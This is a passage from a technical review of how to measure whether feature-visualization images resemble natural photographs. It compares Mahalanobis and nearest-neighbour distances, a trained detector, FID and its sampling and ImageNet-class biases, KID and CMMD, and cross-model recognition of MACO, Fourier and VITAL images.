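The smooth object is closer to the average in straight-line distance, but its Mahalanobis distance is larger because it has an unusual combination of features.

When there are many features, an optimized image with a Mahalanobis distance near zero would be unlike almost any photograph. If the features follow a normal distribution, the squared distance of a typical photograph is about equal to the number of features. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features in its second-to-last layer, so a typical photograph would have a distance of about 45.

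Estimating the covariance matrix is also difficult. ImageNet has at most 1,300 training photographs per class, too few to give an invertible matrix for 2,048 features, so researchers usually share one matrix across classes or add a correction. Mahalanobis distance works best if each class forms a single oval cloud, but Sun and colleagues ran a statistical test on their networks' features and found that those of each class were not normally distributed. If whole lemons and sliced lemons form two separate clouds, the class average lies in the empty space between them, and an image there gets a low Mahalanobis distance although no photograph is nearby. Nearest-neighbour distance doesn't have this problem.

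They also compared how well the two distances detect unusual images. They set each distance's threshold to accept 95% of ordinary images. The figures below are the percentages of unusual images that each wrongly accepted, averaged over several datasets.

| Network and training data | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 (small images, ten classes) | 29.15 | 37.94 |
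| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 54.68 | 87.43 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 38.02 | 63.18 |

Nearest neighbours did better on average, although Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five CIFAR-10 test sets. Later variants of Mahalanobis distance may narrow the gap. On the CIFAR-10 benchmark in *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (2025), the ordinary version averaged 87.88, while a relative version, which subtracts a distance that ignores class, averaged 91.40.

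The unusual inputs in these tests came from ordinary datasets of scenes, digits, plants and the like, so the rankings may not carry over to optimized images. The texture photographs are probably the closest case, since many optimized images repeat one texture across the frame. With ResNet-50, nearest-neighbour distance wrongly accepted 10.90% of the textures, and Mahalanobis distance wrongly accepted 55.80%. With ViT-B/16, nearest-neighbour distance wrongly accepted 39.91%.

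### Scores for counterfactual inputs

A similar problem arises in research on counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual is an altered input that changes a model's prediction, and it is more useful if it could plausibly occur. *GradCFA* (2026) approximates plausibility with distances to the $k$ nearest observed examples, and its formula uses both the smallest and the largest of these distances. Using more than one neighbour should make the result less dependent on a single unusual example.

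*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes an alternative by Van Looveren and Klaise that uses autoencoders, networks trained to compress an input and rebuild it. Their IM2 score compares the output $\Phi_{\text{all}}$ of an autoencoder trained on all classes with the output $\Phi_c$ of one trained only on the target class:

$$\text{IM2}(x^*) = \frac{\|\Phi_{\text{all}}(x^*) - \Phi_c(x^*)\|_2^2}{\|x^*\|_1 + \epsilon}$$

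A low score means the two reconstructions agree, which suggests that the input fits both the data in general and the target class. The score could be computed directly for an optimized image, but the two autoencoders might also agree on a bad reconstruction. For example, if both turn a patch of static into the same grey square, the score is zero. The review also notes evidence that small perturbations can affect autoencoders, which is a concern for optimized images because they often contain faint high-frequency patterns.

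### A trained detector

All the distances so far require someone to choose the features in advance. Geirhos and colleagues instead trained a small convolutional network to learn which features separate optimized images from photographs. They used this classifier as the switch for manipulating visualizations. It has six convolutional layers with 16 channels each and fewer than 30,000 parameters, whereas the networks under study have millions.

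They made the optimized images by running the Fourier method 35 times for each of Inception-V1's 1,000 class outputs and saving 15 images from each run, most of them before the optimization had finished. They trained the detector on 472,500 of these images and about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, and kept the images from some classes for testing. The detector correctly classified 99.66% of the held-out photographs and 99.31% of the optimized images, or 99.49% overall. Because the test images came from different classes, it can't have relied on memorizing particular motifs.

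The detector also remained accurate when the images were made differently. It reached 99.19% accuracy on the robust ResNet-50's images without any retraining. Geirhos and colleagues report that it was just as accurate when they switched off all the random transformations during the search, even though this made the images look substantially different.

These numbers may overstate how easy it is to recognize a finished visualization. The 15 saved images were spaced logarithmically, so they cluster near the start of the search. In a run of 512 steps, about half of them would come from roughly the first 23 steps, when the image is still close to random noise. A separate accuracy for final images would be more informative about finished visualizations.

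High accuracy also doesn't show which difference the detector uses. It might respond to repeated motifs or strange colours, or to something trivial like compression traces. ImageNet photographs are JPEG files, and JPEG compression leaves faint blocky traces that a freshly optimized image lacks. A detector could separate the two sets from those traces alone, even if the optimized images were otherwise indistinguishable from photographs. Saving the optimized images as JPEGs before training the detector would rule this out.

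A detector's accuracy also doesn't measure distance, because once the detector is right almost every time, its accuracy is about the same for slightly unnatural images as for wildly unnatural ones. The plausibility score can at least rank methods whose images a detector would reject equally often.

The result shows that a very small network can compute the difference between feature visualizations and natural images from pixels. A much larger classifier could therefore respond to that difference too, which is all the manipulation required. Geirhos and colleagues tested whether an ordinary classifier actually responds to it by comparing activations inside the network, with other photograph collections as controls.

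A useful follow-up would repeat the detector experiment with only finished images, process all files identically, and leave one visualization method out of training. Geirhos and colleagues made their images with a single software library, so their results don't show whether the detector would also recognize images from MACO or VITAL. If a detector trained directly on a method's images did no better than chance, that would be fairly strong evidence that the images resemble photographs, though only in ways that a network of that size can learn.

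## Fréchet distance between sets of optimized and natural images

The plausibility score applies to each image separately, so it can't show whether a method's images are as varied as photographs. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two sets of images. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to measure how closely a generative model's output matches real photographs. The evaluations of MACO and VITAL use it.

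### How FID turns two sets of images into one number

The calculation starts by running every image through Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, and recording the 2,048 features in its last pooling layer, just before the logits. Each set of images then forms a cloud of points in a space with 2,048 dimensions. The mean $m$ of a cloud gives its position, and its covariance matrix $C$ describes its spread. If the subscript 1 stands for photographs and 2 for optimized images, then

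$$\text{FID} = \|m_1 - m_2\|^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(C_1 + C_2 - 2(C_1 C_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\operatorname{Tr}$ adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal, and $(C_1C_2)^{1/2}$ is the matrix that gives $C_1C_2$ when multiplied by itself.

Two distributions are identical if every function in a rich enough family has the same average over both. Checking every function is impossible, so Heusel and colleagues compare only the averages of the features and of their pairwise products, which is equivalent to comparing means and covariances. They treat each set of features as normally distributed because a normal distribution adds the fewest assumptions beyond a given mean and covariance. For two normal distributions, the formula gives the squared Fréchet distance, also known as the squared Wasserstein-2 distance. This is the smallest average squared distance that the points of one distribution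 would have to be moved to form the other.

With a single feature, the covariance matrices shrink to ordinary variances. Suppose the photographs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the optimized images have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Then

$$\text{FID} = (0-3)^2 + 1 + 0.25 - 2\sqrt{1 \times 0.25} = 9 + 0.25 = 9.25$$

The 9 is the squared gap between the means, and the 0.25 is the squared gap between the standard deviations. If all the optimized images were identical, the second term would rise only to 1, which would raise FID from 9.25 to 10. A complete loss of variety can therefore have little effect on FID when the means are already far apart.

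With two or more features, FID also depends on the correlations between them. Suppose yellowness and pitted texture have the same means in both sets and a variance of 1, but their correlation is 0.8 in the photographs and −0.8 in the optimized images. Each feature matches when measured separately, but FID is 1.6 because the two features don't vary together in the optimized images as they do in the photographs.

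FID can't detect differences beyond the mean and covariance. If half the optimized images have a feature value of −1 and half have a value of 1, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. These images get a perfect score of 0 against photographs whose feature values follow a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, even though most of those photographs have values between −1 and 1.

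Heusel and colleagues tested FID by adding noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls to photographs of celebrities' faces, and by replacing some of the photographs with ImageNet ones. FID rose steadily as they increased the damage. For scale, *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (Chong and Forsyth, 2019) reports an FID of 9.94 for BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet, computed from 50,000 generated images.

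### FID in the MACO benchmark

Fel and colleagues computed FID for the same 500 images per network, one per class, that they used in their plausibility benchmark. They cropped each 512-pixel image to its central 299 by 299 pixels, ran the crops through Inception-v3, and compared the features with those of ImageNet validation photographs.

| Method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 230.68 | 241.68 | 312.66 |
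| Fourier | 250.25 | 257.81 | 318.15 |
| CBR | 247.12 | 268.59 | 346.41 |

MACO scores best on all three networks, but its lead over the Fourier method is only 7.8%, 6.3% and 1.7%, compared with 19% to 40% on the plausibility score. The Fourier method and CBR also swap ranks on FlexiViT. The extractor is the same for all three networks, so we can compare scores across networks, which wasn't safe with the plausibility scores. Every method's images for ResNetV2 are further from photographs than its images for the two transformers.

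Fel and colleagues identify the layer only as the "last layer" of Inception-v3. It could be the usual 2,048 pooled features or the logits, but it can't be the class probabilities, because FID between two sets of probability vectors never exceeds 2.

Their ablation on FlexiViT also includes FID:

| Setting | FID |
|---|---|
| MACO | 211.0 |
| MACO without mask | 208.1 |
| MACO without mask or crops | 299.2 |
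| MACO without mask, crops or noise | 324.5 |
| Fourier | 259.0 |
| Fourier without transformations | 312.5 |

Random crops make by far the largest difference. Without transformations, MACO scores 12 points worse than the Fourier method, although it scores better on plausibility in the same comparison. Fixing the magnitudes to natural values therefore doesn't seem to lower FID by itself. Some of the benefit of cropping may come from how Fel and colleagues compute the score, since they also give Inception-v3 only a crop covering about a third of each image's area.

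MACO's FID on FlexiViT is 230.68 in the benchmark and 211.0 in the ablation. Whatever differed between the two runs changed MACO's FID by 19.7 points, about as much as its 19.6-point lead over the Fourier method in the benchmark. The Fourier method's FID instead rises, from 250.25 in the benchmark to 259.0 in the ablation.

### Too few images for the covariance matrix

A covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries, but 500 images provide only about 1 million feature values. The 500 points can vary around their mean in at most 499 directions, so the measured variance is zero in the other 1,549, even if a larger sample from the same method would vary there. If Fel and colleagues used the 1,000 ImageNet logits instead, the measured variance would still be zero in about half the directions.

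The formula still gives a number, because it never inverts a matrix, but the result is too high on average. Suppose photographs vary independently in all 2,048 features, with a variance of 1 in each. We pick 500 of them at random and compute their FID against the exact mean and covariance of all photographs. The FID should be 0, since the 500 are ordinary photographs. Their total variance is still about 2,048, but it lies in 499 directions instead of 2,048. The term $2\operatorname{Tr}(C_1C_2)^{1/2}$, which should be 4,096, is then at most about 2,022, so the FID is at least 2,074.

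A sample made of 500 copies of one image whose features exactly match the average has zero covariance, so its FID is 2,048, which is better than the real photographs' score. With 50,000 photographs, the same calculation gives about 21, far better than the repeated image. This example exaggerates the problem, because real features are correlated and much of their variance lies in fewer directions, but sampling error always raises the average score.

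Heusel and colleagues generated 50,000 images to compute each score. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) reports that, in a test on ImageNet with 2,048 features, FID clearly separated generated from real images only with more than 2,000 samples.

Using the same number of images for every method doesn't solve the problem. Chong and Forsyth show that the expected score from $N$ images is approximately

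$$\mathbb{E}[\text{FID}_N] \approx \text{FID}_\infty + \frac{K}{N}$$

where $K$ depends on the generator. They trained the same architecture twice and found that which of the two generators had the lower FID depended on $N$. In the example above, the repeated image has no sampling error at all because it never varies, while the real photographs have a large one. A small sample can therefore penalize a method for producing varied images.

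Chong and Forsyth remove most of this error by computing FID on subsets of at least 5,000 images, plotting the results against $1/N$, and extending a straight line to $1/N = 0$. If a method scores 60 with 5,000 images and 55 with 10,000, the line's slope $K$ is 50,000 and the extrapolated score is 50. They accurately predicted scores for 100,000 images from samples of 50,000.

This would be possible for optimized images, because a new random start gives a new image for the same class, but it would be slow. Görgün and colleagues report that MACO takes 23 to 28 seconds per image. At that speed, 5,000 images would take 32 to 39 hours on one machine, and 50,000 would take about two weeks.

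As with the plausibility score, a much easier check is to compute a baseline from real photographs, in this case the FID of 500 photographs, one from each class. Fel and colleagues' table doesn't include this baseline, and Görgün and colleagues leave the FID column blank for ImageNet photographs.

### What one image per class does to the spread

Fel and colleagues describe FID as a comparison with photographs of the same category. But FID requires a covariance, which a single image does not have, so they must have pooled the images from all 500 classes.

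Pooling removes the link between an image and its intended class. If a method produced a bus for the lemon class and a lemon for the bus class, swapping the two images would not change the mean or covariance, so FID would stay the same. The plausibility score detects this error because it compares each image only with photographs of its intended class.

The variance of the photographs has two parts. For a single feature, suppose that the class averages have a variance of 4, and that photographs within each class have a variance of 5 around their average. The total is 9, so the standard deviation is 3. Three methods that each make one image per class could then score as follows, assuming that the sets are large and the means match:

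| What the method produces | Standard deviation | FID |
|---|---|---|
| An image at the exact average of each class | 2 | 1 |
| An image at each class average plus random errors with a variance of 5 | 3 | 0 |
| The same average image for every class | 0 | 9 |

The first method makes the most typical image of every class, but FID penalizes it because its images lack the variation found among photographs of the same class. The second method gets a perfect score because its errors happen to add the missing variance. With one image per class, FID doesn't distinguish spread caused by natural variety from spread caused by artefacts.

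This may explain an odd result for VITAL. In Görgün and colleagues' tests on ResNet-50, FID got steadily worse as VITAL matched its images to more photographs:

| Reference photographs per image | FID |
|---|---|
| 5 | 40.30 |
| 10 | 48.94 |
| 20 | 54.45 |
| 50 | 58.79 |
| 100 | 59.28 |

Over the same range, CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, mostly recognized the intended class more accurately. When VITAL averages the activations of 100 photographs, the target is almost the same whichever photographs it uses, but with five photographs the target depends more on the choice. The images based on five photographs probably keep more of the natural variation within a class, so they have a lower FID even though they are harder to recognize.

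FID changed more predictably when Görgün and colleagues added photographs from other classes to the 50 references. It rose from 58.79 to 72.73 with five added photographs, 86.73 with ten and 113.30 with twenty. When they took the references from the test set instead of the training set, FID was 65.93.

### The same images under two feature extractors

Görgün and colleagues made three images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with every method. In principle, 3,000 images per method are enough for a full-rank covariance matrix, but the three images of each class may be so similar that the extra two add little information.

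Their supplement reports two FIDs for each network. One always uses the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50 as the feature extractor. The other uses features from the network that the images were made for. The scores for 224-pixel images are:

| Network | Feature extractor | MACO | Fourier | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | 360.74 | 422.44 | 58.79 |
| ConvNeXt-base | ResNet-50 | 369.64 | 453.91 | 88.63 |
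| ConvNeXt-base | ConvNeXt-base | 62.55 | 59.60 | 3.92 |
| DenseNet121 | ResNet-50 | 418.60 | 409.89 | 79.40 |
| DenseNet121 | DenseNet121 | 1.80 | 1.63 | 0.27 |
| ViT-L-16 | ResNet-50 | 371.54 | 447.56 | 128.02 |
| ViT-L-16 | ViT-L-16 | 946.96 | 990.51 | 126.29 |
| ViT-L-32 | ResNet-50 | 280.77 | 331.86 | 174.31 |
| ViT-L-32 | ViT-L-32 | 2318.90 | 1983.09 | 147.33 |

The same MACO images for DenseNet121 score 418.60 with one extractor and 1.80 with the other. A score of 1.80 would be excellent for a generative model evaluated with Inception-v3, but here it mostly reflects the size of the feature values. FID is a squared distance, so if every feature were 15 times smaller, FID would be 225 times smaller. The 233-fold drop could therefore come almost entirely from DenseNet's smaller feature values, so scores from different extractors are not comparable.

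The ranking also changes, which a change of scale can't explain. For ConvNeXt-base and ViT-L-32, MACO scores better than the Fourier method with ResNet-50 features but worse with the network's own features. For DenseNet121, the Fourier method is slightly ahead with both extractors. MACO stays ahead for ViT-L-16, but its lead shrinks from 17% to 4%.

Neither extractor is obviously more trustworthy. The visualized network's own features are more relevant for testing whether that network processes the images as it processes photographs. But activation maximization pushes those features beyond their natural range, so a high FID, like an unscaled plausibility score, may partly reflect activation strength. ResNet-50 avoids this problem for the other four networks, but it may miss patterns that only the visualized network detects.

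VITAL has the lowest FID of the three methods in every row, but the size of its lead depends on the extractor. MACO's FID is 1.6 to 6.1 times VITAL's with ResNet-50 features, and 6.7 to 16 times VITAL's with the features of the other four networks. The features of those four networks are the ones VITAL directly adjusts to match photographs, and Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that FID is "aligned with our objective".

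The main paper mixes up the two sets of scores. Its text says that FID uses ResNet-50 features for all architectures, but its table reports scores computed with each network's own features. The ViT-L-16 row, for example, gives 946.96 for MACO, 990.51 for the Fourier method and 126.29 for VITAL. The text also claims that VITAL's scores are more than an order of magnitude better. The table supports this for ConvNeXt-base and ViT-L-32, but VITAL never has a tenfold lead over MACO or the Fourier method when the scores are computed with ResNet-50 features.

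Resolution can also reverse the ranking. On ResNet-50, MACO has a lower FID than the Fourier method with 224-pixel images (360.74 versus 422.44) but a higher FID with 1,024-pixel images (494.57 versus 430.58). Görgün and colleagues found the larger images easier to read, although these images are less natural by FID.

### Sensitivity to ImageNet classes

Both evaluations use extractors trained to sort photographs into ImageNet classes. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) examines how this training affects FID by mapping which parts of a generated image influence the score most. For portraits, these were mostly outside the face. ImageNet has no class for faces, and FID responded more strongly to objects that do have classes, such as seat belts and bow ties.

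They then tried to lower FID without improving any images. They generated 250,000 faces with StyleGAN2 and gave each a weight. They adjusted the weights so that the weighted set had the lowest possible FID, and used them as probabilities to draw 50,000 faces. They repeated the procedure for cats, cars, places and dogs. For faces and cats, the scores changed as follows:

| Feature extractor | Faces, before and after | Cats, before and after |
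|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 5.30 → 1.78 | 8.25 → 3.05 |
| ResNet-50 | 6.11 → 3.85 | 12.33 → 7.17 |
| SwAV (trained without labels) | 1.42 → 1.24 | 2.99 → 2.71 |
| CLIP | 2.76 → 2.64 | 8.94 → 7.98 |

Realistic and flawed images appeared in roughly equal proportions among the faces with the largest and smallest weights. FID for faces nevertheless fell by 66% with Inception-v3, but only 4% with CLIP. Matching only the distribution of each image's most likely ImageNet class lowered the usual FID by about 10%.

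This problem could be worse for feature visualizations, since the search for a class image maximizes an ImageNet logit. If a method filled every frame with a texture that other ImageNet classifiers recognize, one image per class would give a balanced spread of predicted classes, which should lower FID even if no image showed a whole object. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also note that ImageNet classifiers rely on texture more than shape, so a classifier may still recognize a lemon in an image that shows only rind.

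Replacing Inception-v3 with ResNet-50, as Görgün and colleagues do, gives little protection. In the face experiment, the ResNet-50 score also fell by 37%. Both extractors in Görgün and colleagues' comparison are ImageNet classifiers, so agreement between them could reflect their shared training.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID useful because large values indicate failures quite reliably, and improvements in FID after small changes to the same model usually match improvements that people can see. They advise more caution when comparing very different models. Scores in the hundreds are therefore reasonable evidence that something is wrong with a set of optimized images, but MACO's 5.5-point lead over the Fourier method on ResNetV2 is weak evidence that its images are more natural.

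### Substitutes for FID

FID's sampling error comes from its formula, and its sensitivity to ImageNet classes comes from its features. Each of the main substitutes for FID changes the formula, the features, or both.

The Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which Bińkowski and colleagues proposed in 2018, keeps the Inception-v3 features but doesn't need a covariance matrix. It uses a function $k$, called a kernel, to measure how similar two images' features are. If $x$ and $x'$ are two different optimized images, and $y$ and $y'$ are two different photographs, then

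$$\text{KID} = \operatorname{avg}\,k(x,x') + \operatorname{avg}\,k(y,y') - 2\operatorname{avg}\,k(x,y), \qquad k(x,y) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2048}\,x^\top y + 1\right)^3$$

This quantity is a squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Suppose the average similarity is 0.9 between two optimized images, 0.5 between two photographs, and 0.4 between an optimized image and a photograph. KID is then 0.9 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.6. If the optimized images were just more photographs, all three averages would be about 0.5 and KID would be close to 0. A method that makes nearly the same image every time raises the first average, so KID also rises when the optimized images lack variety.

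KID gives the right answer on average for any sample size because it never compares an image with itself. Chong and Forsyth cite a proof by Bińkowski and colleagues that no estimator of FID has this property. An individual KID score can still be far off, and Chong and Forsyth suggest that this high variance is why few researchers use KID. *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (2022) mentions an empirical comparison in which KID outperformed FID.

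Using one optimized image per class creates a small mismatch even for KID, because some pairs of photographs share a class while no pairs of optimized images do. Photographs that share a class are more similar than most pairs. With 50 photographs from each of 500 classes, about 0.2% of photograph pairs share a class, and leaving them out would remove the mismatch.

KID shares FID's other weakness, since Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' reweighting lowered KID just as much even though they had optimized only FID. They recommend confirming any improvement with a Fréchet distance based on features from a network that wasn't trained on ImageNet classes, such as CLIP, SwAV or even a network with random weights. In one of their examples, Projected FastGAN, which used an ImageNet classifier during training, had about the same FID as StyleGAN2 on faces, although its faces had more visible distortions.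 The CLIP-based distance clearly favoured StyleGAN2, in line with people's judgements.

Stein and colleagues also keep the Fréchet formula and replace only the features, using DINOv2, an image network trained without labels. This may reduce the dependence on ImageNet classes, but it still requires large samples. The large version of DINOv2 produces 1,024 features, and the version of CLIP that Görgün and colleagues used produces 512, so a set of 500 images would still have no variance in some directions of either feature space.

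CMMD, a distance proposed by Jayasumana and colleagues, replaces FID's Inception features with CLIP features and its Fréchet distance with an MMD based on a Gaussian kernel. It looks like a better choice than FID for a benchmark with only 500 images. Its scores would still depend on what CLIP's features capture, and because CLIP was trained on photographs and captions, those features might not capture the fine-grained noise that makes many optimized images look artificial.

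Görgün and colleagues already ran all their images through CLIP to test whether it recognized them. Computing a CLIP-based distance from the same features would have taken little extra work and provided a more independent test than either of their FIDs.

### Settings to report with an FID

Both evaluations report an FID for MACO images of a vision transformer. The score is 241.68 in Fel and colleagues' benchmark and 371.54 for ViT-L-16 with ResNet-50 features in Görgün and colleagues' supplement. Almost every setting differs between the two evaluations, so the lower score doesn't show that MACO worked better in the first.

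| Setting | Fel and colleagues | Görgün and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized images | 500, one per class | Three for each of 1,000 classes |
| Feature extractor | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 or the visualized network |
| Layer | "Last layer" | Second-to-last layer |
| Image size | 299-pixel centre of a 512-pixel image | 224 pixels, with some tests at 1,024 |
| Photographs | ImageNet validation set | Not named in the description of the score |

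For two FIDs to be comparable, the reports need to state at least the following settings:

- **The extractor**, including its exact weights, the layer, the number of features and any rescaling of them.
- **The optimized images**, including the number of classes, the number of images per class, and whether the set includes failed runs. The transparency mask also matters slightly, since removing it changed MACO's FID by 2.9 points.
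- **The photographs**, including their number, the dataset split and the classes. If the optimized images cover 500 classes and the photographs cover 1,000, the two sets will differ even if every optimized image is perfect. Reports should also say whether the method used any of the same photographs to make its images.
- **Image processing**, including cropping, resizing, colour range and file format. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) summarizes work by Parmar and colleagues showing that different resizing code can lead to vastly different FIDs. Resizing could matter even more for optimized images, because shrinking an image can blur away high-frequency noise that a crop would keep.
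- **The estimate itself**, including whether it comes from a fixed number of images or from extrapolation, how much it varies between repeated runs, and what score an equally large set of real photographs gets.

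## Whether other models recognize the image

Distances in feature space depend on which features the researcher measures. A simpler test uses only a classifier's final label. A researcher optimizes an image for a class in network A, gives the image to network B, and checks whether B assigns it to the same class. For $n$ optimized images $x_i^*$ with intended classes $c_i$, the transferability score is

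$$T_{A \to B} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_k b_k(x_i^*) = c_i\big]$$

where $b_k$ is B's logit for class $k$. With the 1,000 ImageNet classes, random guessing would score 0.1%.

Using A in place of B gives own-model accuracy, which shows whether the optimization produced an image of the intended class. It can be well below 100%, because when one logit is raised, another can still end up higher. Suppose the invented lemon image reaches 31 on the "lemon" logit and 33 on the "orange" logit. Network A classifies it as an orange, even though its "lemon" logit is far above the 24 reached by the best lemon photograph.

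### MACO's scores on six classifiers

Fel and colleagues gave their 500 images per network to six other pre-trained classifiers: MobileNet, VGG16, Xception, EfficientNet, DenseNet and the smallest ConvNeXt. The table shows the percentage of images that two of them classified as intended, and the average over all six.

| Classifier | Method | FlexiViT images | ViT images | ResNetV2 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
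| ConvNeXt | MACO | 96 | 84 | 93 |
| ConvNeXt | Fourier | 52 | 55 | 60 |
| MobileNet | MACO | 68 | 48 | 93 |
| MobileNet | Fourier | 38 | 37 | 36 |
| Average of six | MACO | 81 | 64 | 91 |
| Average of six | Fourier | 40 | 40 | 38 |

Across the 18 combinations of classifier and source network, MACO scores between 48% and 97%, and the Fourier method between 20% and 64%. MACO scores higher in every combination, by 11 to 70 points. The standard error of a percentage based on 500 images is at most 2.2 points, so even the smallest lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Fel and colleagues write that MACO beats CBR on every metric they tested, but their transfer table has no scores for CBR.

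Recognition rates depend heavily on the classifier. EfficientNet recognizes 25% of the Fourier images made for FlexiViT and Xception recognizes 61% of them, although both classify ordinary photographs well. The average could therefore be quite different with another set of six networks.

MACO's images for ResNetV2 transfer best but have the worst FID of its three sets. They may transfer best because all six classifiers are convolutional, like ResNetV2, while the other two source networks are transformers. But then the Fourier images for ResNetV2 should also transfer better than those for the transformers, and they don't. Testing the images on a few transformers would help settle this.

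### Low own-model accuracy in a later replication

Görgün and colleagues' results look very different. They made new MACO and Fourier images and gave them back to the networks they were optimized for. These are the own-model accuracies, in percent, for 224-pixel images:

| Network | MACO | Fourier | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 29.43 | 21.30 | 99.90 |
| ConvNeXt-base | 66.07 | 60.07 | 99.97 |
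| DenseNet121 | 9.20 | 15.53 | 99.93 |
| ViT-L-16 | 44.33 | 25.30 | 99.80 |
| ViT-L-32 | 24.87 | 17.03 | 89.60 |

DenseNet recognized 93% of the MACO images made for ResNetV2 in Fel and colleagues' test, but in Görgün and colleagues' test, DenseNet121 recognized only 9.20% of the MACO images made for DenseNet121 itself. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because the images and tests were different. But the network that guided an image's optimization should normally recognize it most easily, so something about the images or the processing must have differed.

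Some of the wrong classifications are similar to the correct one. In an example from Görgün and colleagues, ResNet-50 classified a MACO image for the Maltese dog as a silky terrier, another small long-haired dog, with a probability of 41%. The second most probable class was coral reef, at 20%. For a real photograph of a Maltese dog, the second most probable class was another dog, the Lhasa.

The two papers used different networks. ResNetV2 rearranges the layers inside each block of the original ResNet. Görgün and colleagues also used larger vision transformers and took all their networks from PyTorch's model library. A different version could explain a low score for one network, but MACO's accuracy is below 70% on all five.

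Resolution doesn't seem to explain the gap either. When Görgün and colleagues increased the image size from 224 to 1,024 pixels, ResNet-50's accuracy on MACO images fell from 29.43% to 2.10%, and ConvNeXt-base's fell from 66.07% to 21.07%. Fel and colleagues used 512-pixel images, which should do worse than 224-pixel ones if accuracy falls steadily with size.

The random crops, which make patterns look larger during optimization than in the whole image, are a more plausible cause of the low accuracies, as they were for the weak activations of intermediate neurons. However, Fel and colleagues used crops of the same average size, so the crops could explain why their scores were so much higher only if the six classifiers also received crops. Fel and colleagues cut out the central 299 pixels of each image to compute FID, but they don't mention a crop for the transfer test. Using the same crop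 there would make the patterns about 1.7 times larger than in the whole image.

Another possible explanation is the software. Fel and colleagues used their own library, with the NAdam optimizer and 256 steps. Görgün and colleagues used Adam and don't report how many steps they ran MACO for or what code they used. Too few steps or an error in converting colours could produce weak images. A mistake in the classification step is less likely, because VITAL's images score close to 100% on four of the five networks.

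None of these differences clearly accounts for the gap. Fel and colleagues don't report own-model accuracy, and Görgün and colleagues didn't test their MACO images on other ImageNet classifiers. Testing both sets of images on both groups' networks, with identical resizing, would show whether the gap comes from the images or the tests. Until then, the transfer scores of 82% to 97% for ResNetV2 were measured on only one set of images, and running MACO again may not reproduce them.

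### Recognition by CLIP

Görgün and colleagues did run one transfer test, using CLIP, which was not trained to choose between ImageNet classes. CLIP has an image encoder $I$ and a text encoder $T$, which turn pictures and captions into vectors, and its training brings the vectors of matching pairs close together. To use it as a classifier, they put each class label into 80 caption templates such as "a photo of a {label}" and averaged the resulting text vectors. They then chose the class whose average vector pointed in the direction closest to that of the image's vector:

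$$w_k = \frac{1}{80}\sum_{j=1}^{80} T(p_{jk}), \qquad \hat{c} = \arg\max_k \cos\big(I(x^*), w_k\big)$$

Here $p_{jk}$ is template $j$ filled in with the label of class $k$. This is a zero-shot test, meaning that CLIP gets no additional training on the classes. The percentages of images that it classified as intended were:

| Network the images were made for | MACO | Fourier | VITAL | Photographs |
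|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 12.87 | 6.73 | 66.62 | 69.11 |
| ConvNeXt-base | 7.20 | 2.77 | 63.53 | 65.66 |
| DenseNet121 | 9.33 | 4.87 | 58.70 | 70.64 |
| ViT-L-16 | 3.93 | 1.67 | 68.17 | 64.78 |
| ViT-L-32 | 17.53 | 10.30 | 55.97 | 65.83 |

The photographs are ones that the visualized network classified correctly, so their score differs from row to row. They provide a baseline, which Fel and colleagues' table lacks. CLIP classifies only about two thirds of them correctly, partly because some ImageNet labels are ambiguous ("crane" is both a bird and a machine). A score of 66.62% is therefore close to the score for real images, and VITAL's images for ViT-L-16 score slightly higher than the photographs.

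MACO beats the Fourier method on all five networks, as it did on Fel and colleagues' six classifiers, but both methods do poorly. MACO's score for ResNet-50 rises to only 29.73% when the intended class just has to be among CLIP's five best guesses, compared with 92.23% for photographs.

Poor transfer only partly explains these low scores, since ResNet-50 itself recognized just 29.43% of its MACO images. CLIP recognized at most 44% of those images, a limit it would reach only if ResNet-50 had also recognized every image that CLIP did. The corresponding limit for the Fourier method is 32%. A better test would discard the images that the original network misclassifies, report how many it discarded, and compute the transferability score on the rest.

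Other models may fail to recognize images that the visualized network classifies correctly. ResNet-50 classifies the images DeepInversion generates from it with 100% accuracy, but CLIP reaches at most 29.90% on them. VITAL's high CLIP score is hard to attribute to the visualized network alone, because some of what CLIP recognizes may come from the 50 reference photographs the method uses.

### What agreement between networks shows

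The usual argument for the test is that separately trained networks are unlikely to share the same quirk. If ResNet-50 responds to a faint pattern because of an accident of its training, other networks should not respond to it. An image that many networks recognize is more likely to contain features common to photographs of the class.

This is reasonable but incomplete, because networks can share more than useful features. *Shared Visual Abstractions* (2019) describes a drawing system that arranges simple ink shapes to maximize the response of six ImageNet classifiers to a class. The drawings were printed on paper, and photographs of one print also scored highly on seven classifiers not used to make it. The faint pixel patterns of an adversarial example would probably not survive printing and photography, so the networks must all respond to something more substantial. *Shared Visual Abstractions*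 concludes that such abstractions are shared among classifiers "trained on the same datasets", which is a narrower claim than calling them general features of objects.

Suppose many of the lemon photographs in the training set show a supermarket sticker. If six networks all learned to use the sticker, an image full of stickers would get a perfect transferability score. The image would be a good explanation of all six networks, but their agreement would not show that it depicts a lemon. CLIP is a somewhat better check because it learned from different data, although photographs on the web may have stickers too. Adversarial examples also often transfer between networks, so networks may agree because of patterns that people can't see.

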